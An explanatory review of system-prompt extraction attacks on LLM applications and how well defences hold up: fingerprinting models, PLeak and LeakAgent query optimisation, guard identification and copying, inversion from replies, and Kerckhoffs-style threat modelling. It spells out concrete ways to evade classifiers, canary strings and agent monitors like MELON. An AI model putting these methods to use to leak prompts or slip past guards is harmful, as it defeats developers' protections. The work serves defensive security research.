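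The tool did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85 per cent, mainly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug, another company's fine-tuned version of it. This mistake probably hurts an attacker little, since a close relative makes a good surrogate. New models are a bigger problem, because although a second version of the tool can add them to its database without retraining, its accuracy on models added this way averaged 81 per cent. The tested models are also now old, and all the applications were simulated. An attacker today would have to collect replies from current models, which they can do through the providers' APIs.

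Later work has mostly tried to make fingerprinting more accurate or to extend it to harder cases:

- *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to search for better combinations of LLMmap's questions.
- *AdaptPrint* (2026) generates new questions during the attack and uses the target's earlier replies as reference points. It claims to beat previous methods across a range of system prompts and sampling settings.
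- Han, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPrint*, test whether one model derives from another. They make small changes to each question and compare how the two models' replies change. This could help an attacker find the parent of a model that a company has fine-tuned for its own use.
- *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work that identified the model behind a browsing agent, out of 14 candidates, from the actions and timings that a website recorded. An attacker who can get an application's agent to visit their site might therefore identify the model without asking it anything.

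### Attacking through a surrogate

An attacker can also skip identification and hope that an attack developed on one model works on another. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, tested this on the models of the time. Their method searches for a short string of tokens, often meaningless to a human reader, that makes a surrogate repeat its system prompt. It works as follows:

1. The attacker collects a set $D$ of invented system prompts, 16 by default, and gives each one to the surrogate together with a query $q$ of 8 to 16 random tokens.
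2. They calculate how far the surrogate is from repeating the first $t$ tokens of each prompt.
3. They use the surrogate's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would bring it closer, test the most promising ones, and keep the best. They repeat this until no replacement helps.
4. They increase $t$, typically by 30 or 50 tokens, and search again until the query works for whole prompts.
5. They send several finished queries to the target application, compare the replies in pairs, and keep the longest text that any two replies share.

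In the notation used earlier, where $s_i$ is a token of the system prompt $s$, the quantity that the attacker tries to make small is

$$L_t(q) = -\sum_{s \in D} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(s_i \mid s, q, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1}).$$

The search starts with a small $t$ because a model that has begun to copy a text tends to continue. With surrogate models of about seven billion parameters, the search took about two hours on one A100 data-centre GPU.

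Hui and colleagues optimised four queries on LLaMA-2 and sent them to 50 applications on Poe, a site that hosts chatbots built on several companies' models. They chose applications with public prompts so that they could check the results, but they did not know which model each application used. They recovered 68 per cent of the prompts exactly, compared with 20 per cent for the better of two sets of handwritten queries.

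This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The optimised queries also included an instruction to prefix each sentence, so that a filter for the exact prompt would miss it. The queries recovered 72 per cent of prompts in full, allowing for extra text around the prompt, and Hui and colleagues estimate that the prefix instruction accounts for around 50 of those percentage points. Without it, the optimised queries would apparently have done no better than the handwritten ones, which reached 24 per cent on the same measure.

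In their tests on known models, queries optimised on LLaMA-2 recovered between 92 and 100 per cent of prompts from three other models, while queries optimised on GPT-J recovered only 63 per cent from Falcon. The choice of invented prompts could matter even more. Some queries optimised on prompts that contained only instructions recovered as little as 23 per cent of prompts that also contained worked examples. In one test of sampling settings, PLeak recovered 97 per cent of prompts when the target searched for the likeliest whole reply, and 65 per cent when it chose tokens with some randomness. An attacker with a replica of the right model can therefore still recover fewer prompts if they practise on the wrong kind of prompt or with the wrong settings.

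### How well does transfer work on newer models?

The models in those tests all date from 2023 or earlier. In 2026, *Just Ask* included PLeak in its three-attempt comparison of the Raccoon catalogue with the adaptive agent. That comparison used four newer models, which are also no longer current. The scores are cosine similarities to the known prompt.

| Target model | PLeak | Raccoon | *Just Ask* agent |
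|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.766 | 0.950 | 0.752 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.551 | 0.941 | 0.812 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.722 | 0.757 | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o | 0.454 | 0.701 | 0.727 |

PLeak's score was 41 per cent lower on GPT-4o than on DeepSeek V3. Raccoon's score was also 26 per cent lower, although it uses handwritten requests and has no surrogate to transfer from. Part of PLeak's drop therefore seems to have occurred because GPT-4o was harder to attack with any fixed set of queries. Poor transfer may explain the rest, but PLeak was almost level with Raccoon on Claude Sonnet 4 and far behind it on Gemini Flash, so any loss from transfer does not simply grow with the difficulty of the target. These results also come from a single prompt, which is too little evidence to settle the question. A better test would optimise PLeak's queries on DeepSeek V3, whose weights are public, and compare them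 with queries optimised on a smaller surrogate.

Results on finished products also vary. PLeak scored 0.86 on Gemini CLI but between 0.37 and 0.44 on four other assistants. Its average of 0.50 was below Raccoon's 0.61.

Transfer between models still works sometimes, but an attacker can't count on it. A low score for PLeak is therefore poor evidence that a defence works, because the queries may have failed to transfer to the model. Knowing the exact model version is also more useful to an attacker than it was in 2024, because queries practised on that version don't need to transfer.

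### Can a developer keep the model secret?

If attacks transfer badly between models, hiding the model's identity looks worthwhile. A developer can decline to name the model, replace it every few months, or route queries between several models, such as a cheap one for easy questions. An attack tuned to the old model may fail on its replacement. A router may also send the extraction query to a different model from the one that answered the attacker's fingerprinting questions.

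Pasquini and colleagues tested a defence similar to routing. It flagged replies that named a model or its maker, or that looked like a refusal, and replaced them with either a fixed denial or the answer of another model chosen at random. Both versions cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, and answers from other models worked better because they misled the tool. But when the attacker switched to kinds of question the defence did not flag, accuracy returned to about its previous level.

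The attacker can also avoid suspicious questions. Pasquini and colleagues reached about 90 per cent accuracy with 30 randomly chosen ordinary tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or finding synonyms. If an assistant like Pia refuses tasks unrelated to bicycles, the attacker would have to train the tool on questions about bicycle hire, which a developer can hardly block.

A more ambitious defence is to fake the fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) shows how a dishonest host could fine-tune a weak model to imitate a stronger one's replies to fingerprinting questions. A developer who runs an open model could try the same method to mislead attackers. However, it relies on the narrow range of questions that fingerprinting tools use, so it would probably work less well against an attacker who asks ordinary questions.

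Even if fingerprinting fails, the attacker can guess. Suppose that an application could be using any of four models, all equally likely, and that the attacker has prepared an attack on each that works only on that model. Trying them in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average and never more than four. If a router instead picks one of the four at random for every query, an attacker who keeps sending the same attack succeeds within ten attempts with probability

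$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94.$$

Real attacks sometimes fail, and a guard may notice the failures, so these figures are optimistic for the attacker. But they suggest that keeping the model secret multiplies the number of queries to the target by a small factor. Changing the model often has a similar effect, because the attacker must repeat eight or perhaps thirty questions and then practise again. Each change also makes work for the developer, who may have to rewrite the system prompt and test it on the new model.

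The developer of a public application should therefore assume that the attacker knows the exact version, or can easily find it out, and has practised on a replica. Declining to name the model does no harm, but the defence should still work if the attacker learns the name. A weaker assumption is easier to justify for an internal tool, where every query comes from an identified employee and thirty strange questions might attract attention. Even so, employees may well know which model their company rents. Knowing the version of a closed model does not give the attacker its weights, so attacks that need gradients, such as PLeak, still have to start from a surrogate.

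## Does the attacker know how the defence works?

An attack that recovers the prompt from a replica may still fail on Pia, because the replica lacks Pia's guard. The attacker may also be able to practise against the guard, depending on what they know about it.

Suppose Pia's developer has added three defences. A classifier gives each query a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles an extraction attempt, and blocks any query that scores above 0.7. A filter withholds any reply that repeats eight consecutive words of the system prompt. The prompt also contains a random string, and an alarm goes off if that string appears in a reply. An attacker could have any of five levels of knowledge:

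| What the attacker knows | What they can do to Pia |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any defence | Send requests that worked on undefended models |
| That a defence exists | Avoid obvious requests and vary the wording |
| The design | Ask for a translation or summary, because the filter looks for exact words |
| The design, with a working copy | Test queries on the same classifier before sending any to Pia |
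| The secret settings too | Aim just below 0.7, and remove the random string from anything the reply contains |

These levels don't always build on one another. A customer of a closed commercial guard has a working copy without knowing how it works inside, and a former employee may remember the random string without having the classifier. Attackers rarely stay at the first level for long, because refusals often reveal that a guard is present.

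### Two kinds of "adaptive" attacker

An attacker can be response-adaptive, defence-aware, both or neither. Rewording a query after each refusal makes an attacker response-adaptive, even if they have never heard of Pia's classifier. An attacker who reads about the eight-word filter and asks for a translation is defence-aware, even if they send only one query.

Papers call both response-adaptive and defence-aware attackers "adaptive", so you can't judge how hard a test was from the word alone. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, it means response-adaptive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, use it for attackers who design their attack against a particular defence and have plenty of computing power. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, use it for attackers who rewrite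 the replies they have collected, without feedback from the defence. *PSM* used a fixed set of attacks, so its attacker was neither response-adaptive nor defence-aware. *Just Ask* tests an "aware" defence, but there the defender knows about the attacker, because the system prompt describes the attacker's techniques and how to respond to them.

Whether the attacker knows how the defence works affects how much one can conclude from a good result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an AI agent that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds according to how the defended model responded. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's own code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the true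 leak rate for attacks of that kind would probably be below 0.02 per cent. But an attacker who has read the filter's code may send a different kind of attack, such as a request for the secret in a form that the filter doesn't recognise. The agent may well have tried some of these, but 0.02 per cent is not an upper limit on the leak rate for an attacker who knows the defence.

### What counts as the key?

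The usual argument for assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works is Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) lists six requirements for a cipher that army commanders would use among themselves indefinitely. The second is that the system must not need to be secret, and can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

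Kerckhoffs meant that the tables, code books and machines required to use a cipher must not need secrecy, because too many people hold them and the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, even if every officer and clerk is honest. He wanted the army to accept only methods that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy. A developer can follow the principle without publishing anything, as long as the defence still works if the design gets out.

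Applying this to Pia means deciding which of her secrets are keys. A good key is hard to guess and easy to change, and the attacker can't bypass the defence without it.

The system prompt corresponds to the message rather than the key, because it is what the defence is meant to protect. A filter can use it to recognise leaks, but the prompt would make a poor key because an attacker can guess much of it and the developer can't replace it without changing how Pia behaves. The discount code inside the prompt is closer to a key, because the developer could issue a new one every morning.

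The random string is much harder to guess. If it has 20 characters from an alphabet of 32, there are $32^{20} = 2^{100}$ possibilities, and the application can generate a new one for each conversation. But an attacker who knows about the alarm can learn Pia's rules without knowing the string, by asking her to explain them in other words. The string then doesn't appear in the reply, so the alarm doesn't go off.

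The classifier's threshold makes a poor secret key. If the developer chose it to the nearest hundredth, it has about 100 possible values, or $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can find it in about seven queries. They first send a query that scores 0.5 on the copy and see whether Pia blocks it, then repeat with the midpoint of the remaining range. They can also skip this search and use whichever working query scores lowest on the copy.

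### Guards that anyone can download or buy

Many guards are public models. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 336,000 downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in March 2025 for Meta's LlamaGuard3, and just over a million for AegisPermissive, a guard fine-tuned from an earlier LlamaGuard. A developer can't assume that only defenders downloaded them. A commercial guard is only slightly harder to get, because an attacker can pose as an ordinary customer.

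An attacker with a copy of the defence can send far fewer queries to the real system. Suppose Pia's classifier stops 99 of every 100 extraction queries that an attacker writes, and one in ten of the rest recovers the prompt. Without a copy, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries to Pia on average, all of which appear in the developer's logs. With a copy of the classifier in front of a replica of Pia, they can make those 1,000 attempts in private and send Pia only the query that worked. The 99 per cent block rate holds for a random sample of attacks, so it doesn't apply to a query chosen because it got past the copy.

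The attacker's copy of the guard may not match the deployed guard exactly, because the developer may have fine-tuned the deployed guard or chosen an unusual threshold. An attacker can allow for this by preferring queries that score well below any likely threshold. The attacker also has to know which guard to copy.

Yang and colleagues developed AP-Test to identify which guard an application uses. For each candidate guard, the attacker takes 50 harmless questions and uses the guard's gradients to search for a 32-token string to put in front of each one. The string should make this guard wrongly flag the question as unsafe, while a separate safety classifier still rates it as safe. If the application refuses these questions, it probably uses the candidate guard. To test for a guard on the replies, the attacker asks the application to repeat the text, so that it appears in the reply the guard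 checks.

The test compares the application's refusal rate $r$ with the rate $r_t$ at which the candidate guard flags the same questions on the attacker's own machine:

$$\text{match score} = \left(\frac{\min(r, r_t)}{r_t}\right)^{2}.$$

A score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the guard flags 90 per cent of the questions and the application refuses 70 per cent, the score is about 0.60, and the attacker concludes that the guard is there. If the application refuses only 60 per cent, the score is about 0.44, and the attacker concludes that it isn't.

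The test made no mistakes with four candidate guards, whether the underlying model was Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o, or on 36 applications with different combinations of guards on queries and replies. Fine-tuning did not hide a guard's origin. The strings for the original LlamaGuard scored 1.00 and 0.81 on two Aegis guards derived from it. Giving a public guard some extra training may therefore not stop an attacker from recognising it.

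But the applications in these tests were general chatbots. Pia might refuse all 50 questions because they aren't about bicycles, and then every candidate would look like a match. An attacker would have to start with questions about bicycle hire and check that Pia answers them without the added string. The study also left out filters based on fixed rules, and Yang and colleagues say identifying a fully proprietary guard is harder.

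### What happens when attackers design against a defence

The best evidence that knowing how the defence works matters comes from Nasr and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published or commercial defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some defended against jailbreaks, in which users try to get content that the model's maker forbids. The others defended against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model reads for its user.

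They chose the attack for each defence from four kinds:

- A gradient-based search for tokens that make the attack more likely to work, which they used on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model makes five attempts in a session and sees the reply and a score after each one. After 32 sessions on an example, training adjusts the model's weights towards what scored well.
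- A search in which a language model rewrites the best attempts so far, using a score and comments from a second model.
- A competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences by hand.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Text added to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% on all three |
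| Training the model to resist attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate classifiers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% on MELON |

For comparison, a standard fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. The human competitors beat every challenge they faced. On a subset of scenarios where the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, the humans collectively succeeded every time.

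Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers feedback and a lot of computing power as well as knowledge of the defences, so knowledge alone may not explain all of these results. The attacks that beat the three prompt-based defences were of the same kinds that worked on undefended models. Knowing the design probably contributed little there, and many attempts with good feedback would have been enough. The human competitors also often had only limited information.

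The results on MELON come closest to measuring how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON protects an AI agent by running it twice on the same material, replacing the user's request with a dummy request to summarise on the second run. If the agent uses the same tools both times, the instruction to use them must have come from the material, so MELON raises an alarm. Without knowing this design, the automated search succeeded 76 per cent of the time because it found attacks that took effect only in the first run. Once the attacking model had the details from the MELON paper and its code, it wrote attacks that told the agent to ignore the injected instructions when summarising. The success rate rose to 95 per cent, which cut the attacker's failures by almost four fifths. This is one defence on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, but it suggests that secrecy had some value and still left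 the defence far from safe.

Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The attackers did not need to learn the key. They wrote text that still let the model repeat it but redefined the task the model was supposed to do afterwards. Pia's random string has the same weakness, since the attacker can succeed without triggering the check.

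The classifier tests also show that an attacker can practise on a guard without knowing how it works internally. Model Armor is a closed Google product, but the search succeeded against it more than 90 per cent of the time when it received the detector's output after each attempt. Anyone who can call a commercial guard directly may get similar feedback. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks either. Many successful attacks resembled ordinary business instructions, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many legitimate texts.

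None of the 12 defences was designed to prevent prompt leakage, so these results apply to it only by analogy. The analogy is good for classifiers that screen queries and for protective text in the prompt, because defenders use the same tools against leakage and attackers can run the same search on a replica. It is weaker for filters on replies, because a developer who knows the system prompt can check each reply against it in ordinary code, and none of the 12 did anything like that. The attacker also gets poorer feedback from the target itself, because it can reply with a made-up prompt that looks like the real one.

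### Rebuilding a guard from its decisions

If a guard is neither downloadable nor for sale, the attacker can try to build an imitation. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, did this to ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, using Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the surrogate guard. Their method repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks or prompt injections.
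2. Have the surrogate respond to them.
3. Send the responses to the target system and ask it to score them.
4. Train the surrogate by reinforcement learning, with the scores as rewards.
5. Find the prompts on which the surrogate and the target differ most, and have the surrogate combine or vary them to make new prompts for the next round.

The fifth step saves queries by concentrating on cases the surrogate still gets wrong. Yao and colleagues report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92 for less than $85 in API fees.

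Those numbers probably overstate how good the copy was. The rule matching rate comes from a multiple-choice test of values across nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, and two systems can agree on nearly all such questions but still block different queries. Yao and colleagues also used other moderation models to judge how harmful each system's responses were. On the jailbreak collection, with LlamaGuard as the judge, ChatGPT scored 0.025 for harmfulness and its copy scored 0.201, eight times as high. This was still an improvement on the best earlier method, which scored 0.254. The gap was smaller for prompt injections, and with GPT-4o as the judge the copies scored slightly lower than the originals.

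It is also not certain what they copied, because ChatGPT's responses reflect the model's own training as well as any separate guard, and the method doesn't distinguish between them. The method also depends on the target scoring text on request. A general chatbot will often do that, but Pia presumably wouldn't, so the attacker could learn only from Pia's replies and refusals.

An attacker on Pia would want to know how often a query that passes the copy also passes the original, and none of these figures gives that. Even a mediocre copy could be useful, though. Suppose the real guard blocks 95 per cent of an attacker's queries, and the copy makes the right decision 90 per cent of the time, both for queries that the guard blocks and for those that it passes. The chance that a query passes the real guard, given that it passed the copy, is

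$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32.$$

The attacker gets past the guard about one time in three instead of one in 20. The advantage would be smaller for an attacker who searches hard for queries that the copy of the guard passes, because this tends to find mistakes that the real guard doesn't share. That is a reason to prefer the real guard where it is available, and to check a copy against the target from time to time.

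### The case for secrecy

Defenders have good reasons not to reveal all this. The strongest is that secrecy forces the attacker to query the target, and the developer can see and limit those queries. AP-Test needs 50 unusual-looking questions for each candidate guard. Yao and colleagues started with 3,600 training prompts for jailbreaks, and at 50 queries a day one account would take 72 days to send each of them once. Extra accounts would be faster but cost more. If the guard is published, the attacker can avoid all these queries. Publishing a design improves security only if other people examine it and report what they find, and a small company's home-made filter is unlikely to attract much review.

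A second reason is that most attackers are probably unprepared. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, an instruction in the system prompt not to disclose it made all the tested attacks much weaker. Scores for recovering the core of the prompt fell more than scores for general similarity. None of these attacks had been designed to get past a defence. Nasr and colleagues broke every classifier they tested, but they accept that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A developer who faces many casual attempts and few serious ones may care more about the casual ones.

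However, an unprepared attacker can quickly become a prepared one. Attackers share what they find, so one skilled person may be enough to make a hidden design public.

The third reason is that a defender can keep changing the settings, which Yao and colleagues suggest as a countermeasure to their own attack. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard that the security company Sangfor put into production on 30 March 2026. From April to June, a monitoring system looked for threats that got past the guard. The researchers picked six, including attacks rewritten in classical Chinese or mathematical symbols, and trained a new version of the guard on each in turn. An attacker who had built a copy in April would have been practising on an old version by June.

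Kerckhoffs answered much the same argument from some of his contemporaries, who said that a battlefield order needs to stay secret for only three or four hours and that an army could always change the key. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, and that once the enemy had broken a key, it could instantly read everything else written with that key. He agreed that a cipher must let its users change the key, but called this a deceptive advantage ("avantage trompeur") that they shouldn't count on during a long campaign.

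This reply is less convincing for software. An army had to get a new key to scattered commanders, whereas Pia's developer can change a threshold or a random string on one server in seconds. But the point about lasting secrets still applies. Sangfor's researchers trained their new versions on threats that had already got through, but a single successful attack on a guard against prompt leakage may reveal the whole prompt, and a better guard next week won't get it back. Changing the settings therefore does much more to protect a discount code that expires tonight than a set of rules the developer expects to use for a year.

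Finally, some researchers withhold secrets from the attackers in their tests. Liu and colleagues study attackers who copy a model by training another one on its replies. These attackers may know the application's subject area or the model family, but not the defence's secret keys, watermark rules or detector thresholds. (A watermark here is a hidden pattern in the replies that a model trained on them should inherit, which lets the owner recognise the copy.) The attackers also never see the replies the model would have given without the defence. It is reasonable to withhold keys and watermark rules, because if a defence depends on a secret key, a test that reveals the key would show only that the defence needs it.

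Their results partly support the case for secrecy. The attackers couldn't see the watermark, so to remove it they had to rewrite every reply, either by paraphrasing it or by translating it into French and back. Both methods weakened the signal of one watermark, Radioactivity, but they also damaged the copied model. Its similarity to the original's replies fell from 0.377 to 0.173 with paraphrasing and to 0.088 with translation. An attacker who knew the watermark might have removed it with less damage, but the benchmark didn't test this.

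Secrecy helped less with detectors that look for suspicious queries. Two of them detected an attack that generated its own series of follow-up questions. But an attack that took questions from a fixed collection looked largely like normal traffic, so the attacker lost little by not knowing the detectors' thresholds. All this concerns copying models rather than prompt leakage, but Pia's classifier could fail in the same way if extraction queries look enough like a customer's questions.

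### Where each assumption fits

Testing a defence against an attacker who knows nothing about it is useful for estimating how many casual attempts it stops, and for ruling out defences that fail even then. Success in this test shouldn't be used to claim that a public application keeps its prompt secret.

A developer can reasonably assume that attackers know only that a defence exists if the developer built it in-house, has never described it, and limits access to a small group of identified users. Kerckhoffs made a similar exception. He thought that many ingenious schemes were good enough for a few people exchanging letters for a short time, and applied his requirements only to systems that many people would use for years. The design must also be hard to guess. Pia's eight-word filter is easy to guess, because a comparison with the prompt is one of the first defences an attacker would expect.

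If a defence has been published or sold, the attacker in a test should know its design. If the guard itself can be downloaded or bought, the attacker should also have a working copy and as many private attempts against it as their resources allow. This takes the developer little effort, because they already have the guard and can build a replica at least as easily as the attacker can. For a closed guard built in-house, a test could instead give the attacker an imitation trained on a limited number of the guard's decisions.

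A test should normally reveal the defence's thresholds to the attacker, since an attacker with a copy of the defence can find a threshold in a few queries or avoid needing it. The test can keep a random string secret if the string is long and the application changes it often, but the attacker should know that the string exists and what it is for. An intruder in the developer's gateway could read the string, but could usually read the system prompt there too.

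## What does it change if the attacker can train models?

An attacker who has a replica of Pia and a copy of her guard can test queries on them by hand, and can also use the results to train a model. They normally can't train the model behind Pia, because an application's customers can send it messages but can't change the model's weights. Some providers let customers fine-tune a rented model, but each customer then gets a separate version, and Pia keeps running on the version her developer chose.

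The attacker can still train a model that writes extraction queries, a model that guesses the system prompt from Pia's replies, a private version of the provider's model, or an imitation of the guard. Each needs different data and access and weakens different defences.

### A model that writes extraction queries

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LeakAgent*, trained an attacking model with reinforcement learning, based on a score for each reply it obtained. (They earlier called the system PrivAgent.) To score a reply, the attacker has to know the system prompt that it should reveal, so the training uses prompts whose text is already public. Nie and colleagues took 88 prompts for training from a public collection and kept 58 dissimilar ones for testing. The training repeats four steps:

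1. The attacking model, an open Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, writes a query of 15 to 64 tokens.
2. The target model receives the query along with a known system prompt.
3. A program scores the reply by how closely it matches that prompt.
4. The training algorithm updates the attacking model's weights according to the score.

If only perfect copies earned a score, nearly every early query would get zero and the model would have nothing to learn from. Nie and colleagues therefore give partial credit. For a system prompt $s$ and a reply $r$, the score is

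$$R(r,s) = 0.9\,S(r,s) + 0.1\,\frac{1}{\big|\,|r|-|s|\,\big|},$$

where $|r|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the two texts. $S$ lies between 0 and 1. It compares the prompt with every passage of the same length in the reply, counts the words that would have to change, and keeps the best match, so a greeting before the prompt does no harm. The second term favours replies of about the right length. These formulas can't be exactly what Nie and colleagues ran, because the second term is infinite when the lengths are equal, and $S$ as they define it gives only about 0.05 to a copy with one wrong word. The code presumably scales both.

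Two other measures are meant to make the attacking model find several kinds of query instead of repeating one. The model samples its first few tokens more randomly than the rest, and it gets a bonus for queries unlike those that have already scored well.

The LeakAgent paper tested the five best queries for each target model, sending each one ten times and keeping the reply closest to the true prompt. This is generous to the attacker, who wouldn't normally know which reply was closest. The table gives the results on ROUGE, which measures shared words. ROUGE is a fairer comparison than the paper's own score, which LeakAgent was trained to maximise. PromptFuzz makes random changes to existing queries, and ReAct-Leak has GPT-4o revise its queries without any training.

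| Target model | Handwritten | PromptFuzz | ReAct-Leak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.611 | 0.716 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.731 | 0.730 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.541 | 0.613 | 0.514 | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o | 0.522 | 0.612 | 0.562 | 0.767 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.376 | 0.456 | 0.540 | 0.655 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.432 | 0.510 | 0.532 | 0.551 |

Training helped on five of the six models, although the gain on Claude 3 Haiku was small. Training and testing took four to six hours, and the attacker needed only public prompts, an open model and permission to set a system prompt on the target model, which any API customer has. However, some training runs failed because of an unlucky random seed.

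The results against a guard matter more for Pia. When Nie and colleagues put Meta's PromptGuard classifier in front of the target model, LeakAgent's score did not change on GPT-4o and fell by 18 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. They had not trained LeakAgent against PromptGuard. Its queries probably got through because they looked unlike the known attacks such classifiers learn to recognise.

They then tried the queries on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store and reported success on all 12, with or without PromptGuard. Handwritten queries had worked on nine applications without the guard and on none with it. But only OpenAI and the developers knew the true prompts, so outside researchers judged whether each recovered text was related to the application. A made-up prompt for a travel planner could also meet that standard, so the result is weak evidence of extraction.

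All these models are now old. Nasr and colleagues provide the more recent evidence that training helps attackers. Their reinforcement learning also updated an attacking model's weights, though not to extract system prompts.

A defender who controls the model's weights, such as a developer running an open-weight model, can train too. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse LeakAgent's queries, then trained LeakAgent again on the result. LeakAgent's score on their own measure fell from 0.718 to 0.063. SecAlign, an earlier method that trains a model to resist prompt injection, kept every attack below 0.1. The low scores need some caution, because an attacking model that never scores well has nothing to learn from, so the second round of training may have stalled.

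SecAlign's score is also misleading because the defence damaged the model. Accuracy on a sentiment classification test fell from 86 to 54 per cent, which is close to guessing. In one of the paper's examples, the model responded to a greeting in French by repeating its instructions almost word for word.

### A model that guesses the prompt from replies

The attacker can also avoid extraction queries by training an inverter, a model that predicts an application's system prompt from its replies. To get training data, they collect many prompts, run a rented model on each, and record the replies. They then ask Pia ordinary questions and run the inverter on her replies.

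What an inverter can recover depends on the questions. Suppose the attacker asks questions $x_1,\ldots,x_N$ in separate conversations and gets replies $y_1,\ldots,y_N$. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two possible system prompts, $s$ and $s'$:

$$\frac{P(s \mid x,y)}{P(s' \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(s')}\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(y_i \mid s, x_i)}{P(y_i \mid s', x_i)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is how plausible $s$ was relative to $s'$ before any questions were asked. Each question then multiplies the odds by how much more likely the reply is under $s$ than under $s'$. If no question mentions a cheaper rival, Pia answers nearly the same way with or without her rule about discounts, so every factor is close to 1. The inverter could then guess the rule only if such rules are common, and it couldn't guess the code WHEEL15. Her two-sentence limit affects every reply, so the inverter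 should find it easily.

In early work, *Language Model Inversion* (2023) used the probabilities of all possible first tokens of the reply, while output2prompt (2024) used only the text of replies. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced PILS, which uses probabilities more efficiently by exploiting how models calculate them.

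For each token it writes, a model first computes a list of $D$ numbers, $h$, and then uses it to give a probability $p_i$ to each of the $V$ tokens in its vocabulary. If $w_i$ is the model's fixed list of $D$ numbers for token $i$, then

$$\log p_i - \log p_V = (w_i - w_V)\cdot h.$$

Each such difference is one linear equation in the $D$ unknown numbers. About $D+1$ probabilities therefore contain all the information in the full set, and the inverter can learn to use them even if the attacker doesn't know the $w_i$. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this meant around 4,600 probabilities per token instead of 100,277. Needing fewer probabilities per token let Nazir and colleagues use 32 or 64 tokens of each reply instead of one. The extra tokens helped because models often repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt later in a reply.

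The inverter was trained on two million instructions. The table shows how often each method recovered the exact hidden prompt from Llama 2 Chat. The figures for *Language Model Inversion* come from a version adapted to that model.

| Hidden text | *Language Model Inversion* | output2prompt | PILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 23% | 21% | 51% |
| Requests for code | 8% | 17% | 61% |
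| Questions to a general assistant | 7% | 1% | 13% |

On the newer Llama 3 Instruct, a version of PILS that used 32 tokens recovered 33, 22 and 5 per cent.

The hidden texts in this table were user requests. System prompts were much harder to recover. On two public collections of them, PILS scored 38 and 34 out of 100 on token F1, which measures how much the words of the guess and the original overlap, regardless of order. It had scored 89 on the user requests. Extra training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44. At that level, an attacker probably learns what kind of assistant it is and some of its vocabulary, but can't rely on the rules in the guess. A guess that described Max, the pizza shop's assistant, might score about as well against Pia's prompt.

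Nazir and colleagues think the likely reason is that providers train models not to reveal system prompts. But they had trained the inverter on user requests, and the improvement from only 50 examples suggests that this mattered too. An attacker with thousands of realistic system prompts might do considerably better. Nazir and colleagues recommend building such a collection.

PILS is also a small threat to Pia, because it needs token probabilities from the service that holds the secret prompt, and Pia's developer doesn't pass them on. Even an application that exposed them might not expose enough. If an API reports only the most likely token's probability, Nazir and colleagues' method finds every other token's probability by raising that token's score until the model chooses it, which takes several queries per token. The API provider can block this by removing the option to adjust scores.

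The attacker can therefore use only inverters that need nothing but text. On the same two collections, output2prompt scored 25 and 32 for Llama 2 Chat. Text-based inverters do seem to transfer better to models they weren't trained on. On Mistral 7B, output2prompt scored 61 for ordinary instructions, while a version of PILS trained on Llama 2 scored 38.

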